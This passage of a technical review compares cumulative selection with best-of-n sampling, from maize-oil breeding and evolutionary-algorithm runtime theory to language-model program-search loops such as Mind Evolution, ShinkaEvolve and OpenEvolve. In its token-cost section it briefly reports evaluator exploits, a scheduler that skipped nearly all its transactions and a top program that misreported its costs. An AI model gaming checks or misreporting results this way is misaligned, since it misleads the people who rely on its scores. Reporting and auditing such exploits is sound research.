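The gain was 0.43 of the original standard deviations per generation. The top fifth of a normal population averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so a little under a third of that advantage accumulated each generation. Progress stayed fairly steady, at 2.2 grams per kilogram per generation in the first nine generations and 1.6 from generation 59 to 100, even though heritability fell from 0.50 to 0.08. By the breeder's equation, the selected ears must have gone from about 4 to about 20 grams per kilogram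 above their generation's average. That is plausible because the high lines had become more variable, as breeders had noticed by 1929. The low-oil line had the same later heritability but made no progress after generation 76, because its kernels had almost no oil left and the ears could not differ much.

After 48 generations, the breeders also started selecting part of each line in the opposite direction to find out whether the line had used up its variation. The reversed high-oil line lost oil, and when they switched some of it back seven generations later, that part gained oil again, so the high-oil line still had plenty of variation to select on.

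The line gained 177 grams per kilogram, which by a rough calculation is more than Robertson's limit. Dudley puts the inbreeding coefficient, roughly the share of the original variation lost to chance, above 0.8 by generation 70. If the loss was steady, 2N_e was at most about 44, and the limit was about 44 × 2.2, or 97 grams per kilogram. Replacing 2.2 with Smith's faster figure of 2.7 still leaves the limit well below the actual gain.

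Part of the excess probably comes from genes that were rare at the start. Dudley reports estimates that the favorable versions had frequencies of only about 20% to 25% in Burr's White. A rare gene contributes little variation at first and more as selection makes it common, an increase that the infinitesimal model leaves out. Mutation is another source. Hill concludes that variation among the founders produced most of the response but that later mutations must have contributed. Consistent with this, mutation at the typical rate would maintain a heritability of about 4% with 2N_e at 44, half of the 8% that breeders observed in the later generations.

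Interactions between genes may be a third source, but geneticists disagree about their importance. Dudley lists them as a possibly important reason for the long response. Hill thinks they have had little influence on responses to selection in general. He points to a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines, in which about 50 locations in the genome affected oil content and their effects essentially added up.

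Even without mutation, selection produced plants that the original field would never have contained. Dudley cites an estimate that 54 genes separate the high and low lines, with the favorable version of each at a frequency of 25%. If the genes are independent, the chance that a random plant carries two favorable copies of all 54 is 0.25^108, or about 1 in 10^65. Sexual reproduction brings the favorable versions together a few at a time over many generations. Barton attributes most of the response in experiments like this one to this reshuffling of existing genes into new combinations.

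Breeding has also made chickens much heavier. Commercial chickens weighed 3.95 kilograms at eight weeks in 2001, compared with about 0.8 kilograms for a line preserved from 1957, and Hill reports that at least 80% of the difference was genetic. The heritability of body weight was still about 25%. The birds' leg strength and survival declined until breeders began selecting for those as well.

### Selection that only reweights

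Breeding rearranges genes into new plants, but selection can also work by changing only how often a generator returns outputs it could already produce. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) do this through distillation, training a language model so that one draw from it resembles the winner of a best-of-n batch from the original model. The trained model can then replace the original for another round.

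If distillation is perfect, M rounds of best-of-n, each followed by distillation, are equivalent to best-of-n^M sampling from the original model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a best-of-n winner ranks below u among the original model's outputs with probability u^n, and so does a single draw from the model trained on those winners. The best of n draws from the trained model ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). Two rounds are therefore equivalent to best-of-n², and the same argument applies to each later round. For example, ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

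The saving in samples grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Best-of-1,000,000 takes a million draws for every answer. Six rounds of best-of-10 take 60 draws per training prompt, plus the compute for training, and afterward each answer takes one draw. But the gain from M rounds of best-of-n has the same bound as the gain from a single batch of n^M draws. For normally distributed scores, that bound is σ√(2M ln n), compared with σ√(2 ln n) for one round, so the gain grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. The table compares perfect distillation with the simple loop, using 10 draws per round. These figures are also calculated.

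| Rounds | Equivalent single batch | Gain from repeated distillation | Gain with fresh variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.54σ | 1.54σ |
| 2 | 100 | 2.51σ | 3.08σ |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3.85σ | 6.16σ |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 9.23σ |
| 10 | 10 billion | 6.45σ | 15.4σ |

The values in the two columns diverge because reweighting narrows the spread of the scores. The standard deviation falls to 0.59σ after one round of best-of-10 and to 0.43σ after two, so each round has less variation to select from. In the loop with fresh variation, the scores of each parent's children have the full standard deviation of σ.

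Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on a model that summarizes news articles. They compared single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 with repeated rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4, replacing the base model every 1,000 training steps. The single distillations stopped improving early, soonest for the smallest batch, while the repeated ones kept raising the reward. But at any given KL divergence from the original model, the two approaches reached about the same score rank. The theory predicts this, because repetition reaches a large n with less compute but does not improve the trade-off between score and divergence. Repetition also has the risks of a large n, since each extra round of best-of-2 doubles the effective batch, and a few rounds too many can push the model well past the point where the true objective peaks.

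Perfect distillation requires the model to make a good output more likely in every round, even if the output is too rare to be sampled. An output with a probability of one in a million, for example, will almost certainly not appear among 60 draws. The model can make it more likely only by generalizing, such as by learning that high-scoring answers share some feature and then favoring every answer that has it. Sriraman and Block's lower bound on the number of samples does not rule this out, because it does not cover methods that train the model. Real training will generalize imperfectly. It may miss good rare outputs or favor new ones that the theory doesn't cover, so n^M is an ideal that a training run may not reach.

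*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n converges to a fixed policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, provided the original model gives every possible output some probability. Such a policy returns only outputs with the highest available score. If each round instead mixes in some of the original model, the process converges to a compromise between beating other policies and staying close to the original model.

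A program-search loop can avoid the square-root slowdown without changing the model's weights, because each new parent changes the prompt. A program with a probability of 10^−50 when the model sees only the starting code might be a fairly likely edit of the twentieth parent. The loop never has to draw that program from the original distribution, but it does need a chain of intermediate programs, each likely enough to be generated from the one before and good enough to survive selection.

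## When does accumulation add little?

Breeding from the best candidate helps only if its children tend to score higher than the children of an average candidate. Otherwise each child is in effect a fresh sample, and cumulative selection does no better than best-of-n.

The parent–child correlation shows how close a search is to the case where accumulation adds little. At 0, a parent's score gives no information about its children's scores. At 1, if parents' and children's scores are equally spread, children keep all of their parent's lead over the average, on average, which corresponds to a heritability of 1. *Genetic algorithm dynamics on a rugged landscape* bases a simple model of evolutionary search on this correlation, and the model reproduces the main features of the searches it was compared with.

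Even with a high correlation, most children can be worse than their parent, because a random change is more likely to damage a good candidate than to improve it. *Local search heuristics* (2007) groups candidates by how their neighbors (the candidates one change away) score. All the neighbors of a very poor candidate are better than it is. For a fairly good candidate, the average neighbor is worse but some are better, so progress depends on finding the better ones. At a peak, no neighbor is better, so the climb ends.

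### Counting bits, needles and traps

Runtime theory is a branch of computer science that studies how many candidates a search must try on average before it finds the best one. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes the field's simplest evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. The parent is a string of L bits. The child is a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/L, and it replaces the parent unless it scores lower.

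In the easiest test problem, the score is the number of ones in a string of L bits. When k bits are still wrong, the chance of flipping one of them and no others is at least k/(eL), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the average waits for each correct bit, as with the weasel program, gives at most eL × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L) tries. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA* (2019) also gives this bound, which grows roughly as L log L. For 100 bits it is 1,410 tries. Blind search, which draws random strings until it hits the right one, needs 2^100 tries on average, about 1.3 × 10^30.

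In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, only the string of all ones scores higher than the rest. All other strings tie, so the algorithm moves among them at random. It needs about 1.58 × 2^L tries, according to results collected in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020). That is somewhat worse than blind search, because about 37% of children are exact copies of their parents and scoring them again wastes effort.

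The rule for ties matters a great deal here. If the algorithm kept the parent at every tie, it would almost certainly never leave its starting string, because a random 100-bit start has about 50 wrong bits and the chance of flipping exactly those 50 in one try is about 1 in 10^100.

In a deceptive problem, or trap, steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution. In one example with 100-bit strings, all ones scores 100 and every other string scores one less than its number of zeros. The algorithm quickly reaches all zeros, which scores 99. It can then improve only by flipping all 100 bits at once. The chance of that is 1 in 10^200, so blind search would find all ones far sooner.

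Whether the trap matters depends on what the last point is worth. The climb reaches 99 within about 1,400 tries, whereas the best of 1,400 random strings would score about 66. But that higher score has no value if only the string of all ones is useful.

A problem can also be deceptive in only some parts. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) considers a string divided into blocks, each a small trap. With 20 blocks of five bits, the algorithm must flip all five bits of a block at once, but it keeps each block it solves. The table compares the four problems for strings of 100 bits, with figures calculated from the runtime formulas.

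| Problem | Average tries, one-parent algorithm | Average tries, blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ones | At most 1,410 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 20 traps of five bits | At most about 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Needle in a haystack | 2.0 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| One trap of 100 bits | About 10^200 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

A problem is harder for the algorithm when more bits have to change together before the score rises. If the last three bits must all change at once, the wait is between 1 million and 2.7 million tries by Lehre and Oliveto's bounds, and each further bit multiplies it by about 100. Occasional large mutations limit how long this wait can get. Doerr cites a version of the algorithm that varies its mutation rate at random, with high rates rare but not negligible. On any problem, its runtime exceeds that of blind search by at most a factor that grows as a power of L.

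### Interactions between sites

Kauffman's NK model makes it possible to vary the difficulty gradually. Each of L sites contributes to the score, and its contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. The model assigns a random value to every combination of those states, and the total score is the sum of the contributions. (N is the usual name for the number of sites, here called L.)

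*Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for how similar the scores of nearby candidates are. Changing one site replaces an average of K + 1 sites' contributions and leaves the rest unchanged. The correlation between parent and child scores after a single change is therefore 1 − (K+1)/L, where L is the number of sites. With 100 sites, the correlation is 0.99 when K is 0 and 0.90 when K is 9. When K is 99, it is 0 because any change replaces every contribution.

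When sites don't interact, each has one best state regardless of the others, and selection always reaches the global optimum, the highest-scoring candidate. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) uses the example of a bacterial genome with 5 million sites, each with four possible nucleotides. A random starting genome has the wrong nucleotide at about three-quarters of its sites, so selection has to change nearly 4 million of them.

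With maximal interaction, selection stops after about ln(3L−1) improvements, or 17 for the same genome, because it has reached a local peak, where any change to a single site lowers the score. Only about one site in 300,000 differs from the random start, so the final genome is still almost entirely random.

There are so few steps because each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Let q be the fraction of all genomes that score higher than the current one. With maximal interaction, an improving change lands at a random point within that fraction, so it multiplies q by a random number between 0 and 1 whose natural logarithm averages −1. A genome has 3L neighbors, so improvements become unlikely once q falls below about 1/(3L), which takes about ln(3L) steps.

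Always moving to the best neighbor shortens the climb further. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, report that this greedy climb lasts only 1.72 steps on average on long strings of bits with maximal interaction. Its end point outscores all but about 0.4/L of strings, where L is the number of bits. For 1,000 bits, that is as good as the best of about 2,500 random strings. The climb scores about 2,700 strings, including the last check that no neighbor is better, so it does about as well as best-of-n does with the same number of scored strings, as a correlation of zero implies.

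Maximal interaction is an extreme case, and Hwang and colleagues note that measured biological landscapes are less rugged. On landscapes of intermediate ruggedness, a loop can make real progress and still stop at a peak well below the highest. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes variants that can take longer jumps over the low-scoring valleys between peaks.

### Large changes, lost diversity and noisy scores

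Even bit-counting becomes hard if children differ too much from their parents. When each bit flips with probability p, a child keeps on average a fraction 1 − 2p of its parent's lead over a random string. If a parent has 90 of its 100 bits correct, about one child in 25 is an improvement at a flip probability of 1%. At 10%, about one in 1,400 is, because a typical child has nine correct bits flipped and one wrong bit fixed. At 50%, the child is a random string, and the chance of improvement is about 1 in 6 × 10^17.

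*Fitness Probability Distribution of Bit-Flip Mutation* (2013) cites a proof that the one-parent algorithm is efficient on bit-counting only if the flip probability is at most of order (log L)/L. At a flip probability of one half, the algorithm takes about 2^L tries on every function in the class that *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (2012) studies. But on fully deceptive problems, one half works better than the usual 1/L, because at 1/L the offspring resemble their parent and the search stays near the wrong peak.

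A loop with many parents can lose its variety. If the current leader's descendants double each generation, they fill a population of 100 in seven generations. This does no harm in bit-counting, where a single parent is enough to reach the top. But it leaves the whole population climbing one peak on a rugged landscape, and combining two nearly identical parents produces little that is new. FunSearch's separate islands slow the loss of variety by letting several lineages develop independently.

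Noise also does more harm as a search progresses. If the spread of true scores stays constant, noise only slows the gains. But near a peak, the true differences between candidates shrink, while the noise may not. If the standard deviation of the true scores is a third of the noise's, only a tenth of the winner's measured lead is real on average.

A lucky score can also block later improvements if the loop never re-scores its leader. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high. A new child that is actually one point better has only about a 1-in-80 chance of beating it. Re-scoring the leader helps when the error varies from run to run, but not when it comes from a fixed validation set that happens to suit that candidate.

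Doerr lists several proofs that noise, or selection that favors good candidates too weakly, can make runtimes nearly exponential in L. He also proves that several simple algorithms still need at most exponential time on problems like bit-counting, where changing a zero to a one never lowers the true score, provided that some fixed share of evaluations is free of noise. Noise can thus make such a problem take about as long as a needle search, but not as long as the worst trap.

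### Language models as the source of variation

Language models can make larger useful changes than blind mutation can, but a model's changes are not independent, and it may keep proposing the same ones.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite small programs for steering an agent around a grid, 300 times in each chain. The process was neutral, meaning it kept whatever the model wrote instead of selecting for a high score. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited, so each of these chains produced at most about 20 new structures. Most changes only swapped details, such as left for right, within the same template.

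A standard method that replaces a random part of the program with random code did not converge similarly. The programming language in these tests was tiny, and the model received only the current program, so a system that uses ordinary code and gives the model its past attempts may repeat itself less. Still, the result suggests that a loop can run short of new variation even when selection isn't narrowing the population.

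A model can also get stuck on a plateau, where every edit it tries scores the same. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, had a model improve a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories. The starting prompt scored zero because it omitted the category names, which appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers. Early rewrites changed only the formatting and also scored zero. The loop accepted only rewrites that scored higher, so it kept returning to the starting prompt, and average accuracy at the end was 37%.

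Adding a one-sentence instruction to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt raised accuracy to 86%. So the prompt could be improved in small steps on this task, but the model's usual edits missed them. When every rewrite started from the original prompt instead of the best one so far, accuracy with the same instruction was only 32%, because the prompt contained only the four category names in the first round's feedback. On a translation task whose starting prompt already listed the possible answers, the instruction lowered accuracy by six points.

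### What predicts a good search

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on eight tasks in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, the broadest comparison of models in this role. The tasks were planning short routes through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for summarizing or simplifying text, finding equations for two oscillators, and writing rules for packing items into bins on two datasets. For each task, every model started from the same initial candidates and ran for 30 generations, normally with 10 children in each. Parents came from the top fifth of the population. Each model ran twice on each task.

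The researchers measured a model's first-attempt ability as the best score among 12 answers it gave without any parents to work from. They measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For routes, this distance was the share of connections between cities that differed. For equations and packing rules, it was the difference in behavior on a fixed set of inputs, and for prompts, the difference in meaning measured by another model.

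Two further measures track progress. The breakthrough rate is the share of generations that improve on the best score so far. The local refinement rate is the share of valid children that beat the parents shown in their prompt. The table shows how much of the within-task variation in final scores each measure or combination of measures explained.

| Predictor of final performance | Variance explained |
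|---|---|
| Average novelty | 0.1% |
| First-attempt ability | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 19.8% |
| First-attempt ability and breakthrough rate | 24.6% |
| First-attempt ability and parent–child distance | 20.4% |
| First-attempt ability, parent–child distance and local refinement rate | 36.7% |

The 10.3% for first-attempt ability understates its value for comparing models in general. When each model's scores are averaged over the tasks, first-attempt and final performance have a correlation of 0.88, calculated from the paper's results, so first-attempt ability accounts for about 78% of the variance between models. It is still a poor guide to which model will do best on a particular task, though some of the unexplained variation is probably chance, since each combination was run only twice.

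Even the averages included exceptions. Mistral-24B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, ranked seventh on first attempts and first after evolution. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation, but four models had overtaken it by the end.

Larger steps from parent to child were associated with worse final scores. This association almost vanished once the analysis accounted for the local refinement rate, which suggests that large steps hurt mainly because fewer of them produce improvements. The same happens in bit-counting when the flip probability is too high. Novelty was associated with more breakthroughs within a generation, but mainly when that generation's candidates were close together rather than scattered.

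The breakthrough and refinement rates come from the same runs whose results they are used to predict. A search reaches a high final score by improving on its earlier scores, so some correlation is inevitable. The rates are more useful for describing successful searches than for forecasting which model will succeed.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They paired models with similar first-attempt ability but different refinement rates, then had the weaker refiner write a growing share of the children. Final scores fell steadily on the 60-city route and bin-packing tasks, and less consistently on summarization. However, the researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of that rate.

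For two of the models, they also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On route planning, the settings with higher refinement rates also had higher final scores, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On equation discovery, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, too weak to rule out chance with eight settings each. The 15 models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are much less capable than current ones, so the results may differ for newer models.

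## Do language-model search loops beat independent sampling at equal cost?

Language-model search loops usually do at least as well as independent sampling, but their lead ranges from zero to 40 percentage points. It varies with the task, the model, the starting program, and whether the researchers held equal the number of programs written, model calls, dollars spent, or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

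### Evidence for loops

Loops had one of their largest leads over independent sampling on planning problems. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested a loop called Mind Evolution on tasks such as planning a trip around a traveler's preferences and limits. A language model writes a population of plans, and a program scores them and identifies their faults. The model then revises and combines plans to make the next generation.

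On the TravelPlanner benchmark, a single answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 5.6% of the time. Choosing the best of 800 independent answers raised the success rate to 55.6%, according to Kowatek's *DeepMind’s new inference-time scaling technique improves planning accuracy in LLMs*. A summary by OwnYourAI gives 82.8% for sequential revision, in which the model repeatedly corrects a draft using feedback, and 95.6% for Mind Evolution.

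If each draw had a 5.6% chance of producing a valid plan for every trip, 800 draws would all fail on only about one trip in 10^20. Best-of-n failed on 44% of trips, so the chance per draw on those trips was probably around one in a thousand or less. Mind Evolution can reach such rare plans by improving partly correct ones.

Mind Evolution received written feedback that best-of-n did not, so selection does not explain all of its lead. OwnYourAI reports that the critic step and the evaluator's comments raised success from 46.1% to 91.1% in a separate test. Sequential revision, which also uses feedback, beat best-of-n by 27 percentage points, compared with 40 for Mind Evolution. Lee and colleagues report that Mind Evolution's advantage over both methods held when they controlled for inference cost, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as more cost-effective than sequential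 revision. Mind Evolution needs a program that can evaluate a plan and identify its flaws, and many tasks have none.

Hill Sampling, the loop that keeps only its best program so far, gives a cleaner test of inheritance. Beck and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the starting program, on three mathematical problems. They ran each method three times per problem, with 12,800 model calls per run on circle packing, 38,400 on a problem about sets of integers, and 5,120 on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. Both methods put one program in each prompt, so with equal calls they should use roughly the same number of tokens unless the evolving program grows much longer.

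The goal in circle packing is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square with the largest possible total radius. Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. Hill Sampling also did best on the minimum-overlap problem, where the goal is to find a function whose worst overlap with any shifted copy of its complement is as small as possible. Repeated sampling had a high average there, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best.

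The goal in the sets problem is to find a finite set of integers with many distinct differences between its members but few distinct sums. The methods did not differ significantly on it, and each had a run that reached the same top score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. Hill Sampling never improved on the set it found in the second round. One likely cause is the starting code, which searched among integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. When Beck and colleagues later ran a different model without the starting code and told it what good sets look like, it reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

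On the minimum-overlap problem, adding any of the tested features of more elaborate loops, such as keeping several top programs, preserving deliberately different ones, or evolving separate populations, lowered the score. A single parent was enough in the cases where inheritance helped.

### Simple baselines at $20 per problem

Elaborate search loops look less impressive when simple methods have the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave three methods $20 each on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with few expert hints.

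ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop similar to AlphaEvolve, ran for 500 to 800 generations on this budget. In independent sampling, the model generated a new program each time. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model generated a batch of programs, received a random selection of the programs that had run without errors, and generated another batch. This method used the scores only to pick the best program at the end. The table shows the best value each method found.

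| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
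| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling tied ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and beat it on two others. Conditioned sampling tied it on the same two and beat it on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so another run might reverse some of these results. Still, a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve would probably have shown up across nine problems.

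Conditioned sampling applies almost no selection, because any program that runs can influence the next generation, whatever its score. It beat independent sampling on four problems, tied on three and lost on two. ShinkaEvolve, which selects by score, beat conditioned sampling on three problems, tied on two and lost on four. Building on earlier programs seems to have helped a little, but favoring the high scorers had no visible benefit at this budget.

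Inheritance can also help without an evaluator when models answer ordinary questions. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) keep 16 answers to a question and repeatedly replace them with new ones. The model writes each new answer after reading four randomly chosen old ones.

On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single answer was right 43.9% of the time. Majority voting over independent answers reached 68.3%, and recursive aggregation with the same budget reached 73.2%. On problems from HMMT, another competition, recursive aggregation had a larger lead over voting, at 47.6% to 35.0%. Voting was slightly ahead on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, at 48.2% to 47.4%. Recursive aggregation involves some selection, since the model can keep the sound steps from the answers it reads and drop the others.

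Methods that tie at $20 might not tie with a larger budget. The kissing-number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the best of the three methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so either of those or its search loop could explain the gap.

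### The cost of a proposal

Researchers usually compare a loop with independent sampling by giving both the same number of proposals (candidate programs). Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that this gives the loop about six times as much computation as independent sampling.

The researchers replayed the logs of 600 runs covering five tasks and three search loops: OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Each loop ran 40 times on each task, for 200 iterations per run, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. For comparison, the researchers collected 8,000 independent attempts at each task, written from the task description alone.

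An independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, depending on the task. A proposal used an average of 23,000 tokens under OpenEvolve, 27,000 under EvoX and 33,900 under AdaEvolve. Much of the difference comes from the prompt, which in a loop includes the program being edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. An independent sample needs only the task description. Loops also use tokens on retries and, in some cases, on calls that adjust the search strategy. Counting model calls instead of proposals corrects little of this difference, because later calls are longer than earlier ones.

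To compare the methods at equal tokens, the researchers calculated the expected best score for each budget. Suppose the M independent programs are ranked from worst to best. The chance that the best of m randomly chosen programs is the one at rank i is

C(i−1, m−1) / C(M, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each program's score by this chance and adding up the results gives the average best of m.

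They did a similar calculation for groups of loop runs, splitting the budget evenly among k runs and using the k that gave the highest score. This favors the loops slightly, because a user would not know the best k in advance.

Two of the tasks are geometric: circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a small triangle. The remaining tasks concern computer systems: sending data cheaply between cloud regions (Cloudcast), ordering transactions, and scheduling the servers that run language models (PRISM).

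The table gives the range across the three loops. A value of 1.04 means the loop's best score was 4% higher than sampling's at equal tokens. The second and last columns are for gpt-5-mini. The second model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the geometric tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the others.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Loop ÷ sampling, gpt-5-mini | Loop ÷ sampling, second model | Gain from last doubling of samples |
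|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | 1.37% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | 0.00% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 | 3.63% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 | 0.38% |

With gpt-5-mini, the loops led by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and loop, except for one where sampling was slightly ahead. On the other three pairs, all on Heilbronn, the loops led by 23% to 28%. These figures exclude programs that exploited loopholes in their evaluators, such as a transaction scheduler that skipped nearly all of its transactions.

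The loops led sampling by 9% on average when both made the same number of proposals, and by 7% when both used the same number of tokens. Equal tokens gave sampling more attempts, but these helped little because its best score had nearly stopped rising on most tasks. Oved and colleagues call the loops' margin "often an accounting artifact", but once they had removed the cheating programs, most of the leads were small even with equal proposals.

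The comparison also ends when the pool of independent samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then the loops have used only about a fifth of their logged programs and are still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat the loops' leads as lower bounds. If each doubling of the samples helped as much as the last one did, sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples, to make up a 23% deficit on the Heilbronn problem.

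A lead of a few percent can also matter in mathematics. On circle packing, Hill Sampling's record beat the previous published one by less than one part in 100 million. A packing 4% below the record would not interest a mathematician, and drawing more samples from gpt-5-mini was not improving the result. But an engineer might give up 4% of a scheduler's performance for a simpler method.

A comparison at equal tokens is likely to disadvantage loops more than one at equal dollars, because many of a loop's extra tokens are ones the model reads, and providers usually charge less for those than for tokens it writes. But Gideoni and colleagues set their budgets in dollars, and ShinkaEvolve still had no clear advantage.

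Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the unit of cost. On the three computer-systems tasks, the loops' average lead at equal tokens was 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 2% with gpt-5-mini. The lead was at least 6% on all nine pairs tested with Gemini. The near parity on 12 of 15 pairs is therefore a result for one small model, gpt-5-mini. The contrast between the two geometric tasks did hold with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the loops again helped much more on Heilbronn than on circle packing.

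### Dividing a budget between runs and generations

A user with a fixed number of model calls can also choose a split between the extremes of one big batch and one long lineage. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) divides C calls into T generations of N children each, with the best program so far as the parent. One generation of C children is best-of-n sampling.

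The experiments covered three geometric problems, with budgets of 8 to 512 calls, open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and ten runs per setting. A score of 1 matches the best published solution. In this simple loop, the computation per call varied by less than 15% between different splits of the same budget. Cumulative selection therefore need not use six times as much computation per candidate, although loops that put a growing archive in the prompt do use more.

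With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best split beat best-of-n by 0.119 on circle packing and by 0.102 on a problem of placing 16 points to minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them. The researchers picked the best split after seeing the results, so luck accounts for some of these leads. A check without that bias confirmed a gain on the distance problem, but the result on circle packing was less clear.

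For scores not yet close to the maximum, the results roughly followed

ln(1 − V) = β₀ + a ln T + b ln N + c ln T ln N

where V is the average best score, so 1 − V is the gap to the best published solution. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each model and problem.

On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-8B, a is −0.363 and b is −0.168. Doubling the number of generations in a run with one child per generation therefore narrows the gap by 22%, while doubling the size of a single batch narrows it by 11%. On circle packing the figures are 34% and 29%, so adding generations has a smaller advantage there. The token study found the same contrast between the two problems using different models and loops.

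When c is negative, a mixture of the two can be best. For a fixed budget C, setting the derivative to zero gives

ln T = (ln C)/2 + (a − b)/(2c)

as long as the result lies between 0 and ln C. On the distance problem with 512 calls, this works out at about 15 generations of 33 for Qwen3-8B and 56 generations of nine for the 14-billion-parameter model. On the Heilbronn problem, the formula recommends 512 generations of one. Xing and colleagues present the formula as a summary of their data, and it may not predict the best split on other tasks.

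In the idealized model with a constant supply of variation, very small generations were always best. Real searches can do better with larger generations when few of the language model's first attempts use a good method, because a larger batch is more likely to include such an attempt for later generations to refine.

Results from a long lineage can also vary greatly between runs. Xing and colleagues ran the 512-generation version ten times with identical settings. It reliably reached high scores on circle packing, but on the other two problems several runs got stuck well below the best. Papers often report only the best run, which hides this variation. The FunSearch researchers, however, reported that 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

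Running several lineages at once reduces the risk. A single Qwen3-8B lineage needed about 657 × 10^15 arithmetic operations to reach 0.95 on the distance problem in at least 90% of cases. Spreading calls at random over ten lineages cut that to 200 × 10^15. Giving more calls to the lineages that looked promising cut it to 118 × 10^15, but most of the reduction came from having more than one lineage.

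Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined in *Evolution or Illusion?* how the number and length of runs affect OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Even with 8,000 proposals available, EvoX got its best PRISM result from runs of only 60 iterations. No one yet knows how to predict the best combination of run count and length without trying many of them.

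The number of runs can also change which loop looks best. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score with one run (0.0304, against 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX was slightly ahead when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs (0.0352 against 0.0350). Oved and colleagues found a larger reversal on Cloudcast, where EvoX went from last to first. However, their later audit found that EvoX's top-scoring program on that task had misreported its costs, so the reversal may not be real.

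This helps explain why ShinkaEvolve did poorly at $20 per problem. Gideoni and colleagues spent its whole budget on one long run, whereas each loop in the token study used the number of runs that suited it best. Whether a loop beats independent sampling can depend on how its budget is divided among runs.

### What the search starts from

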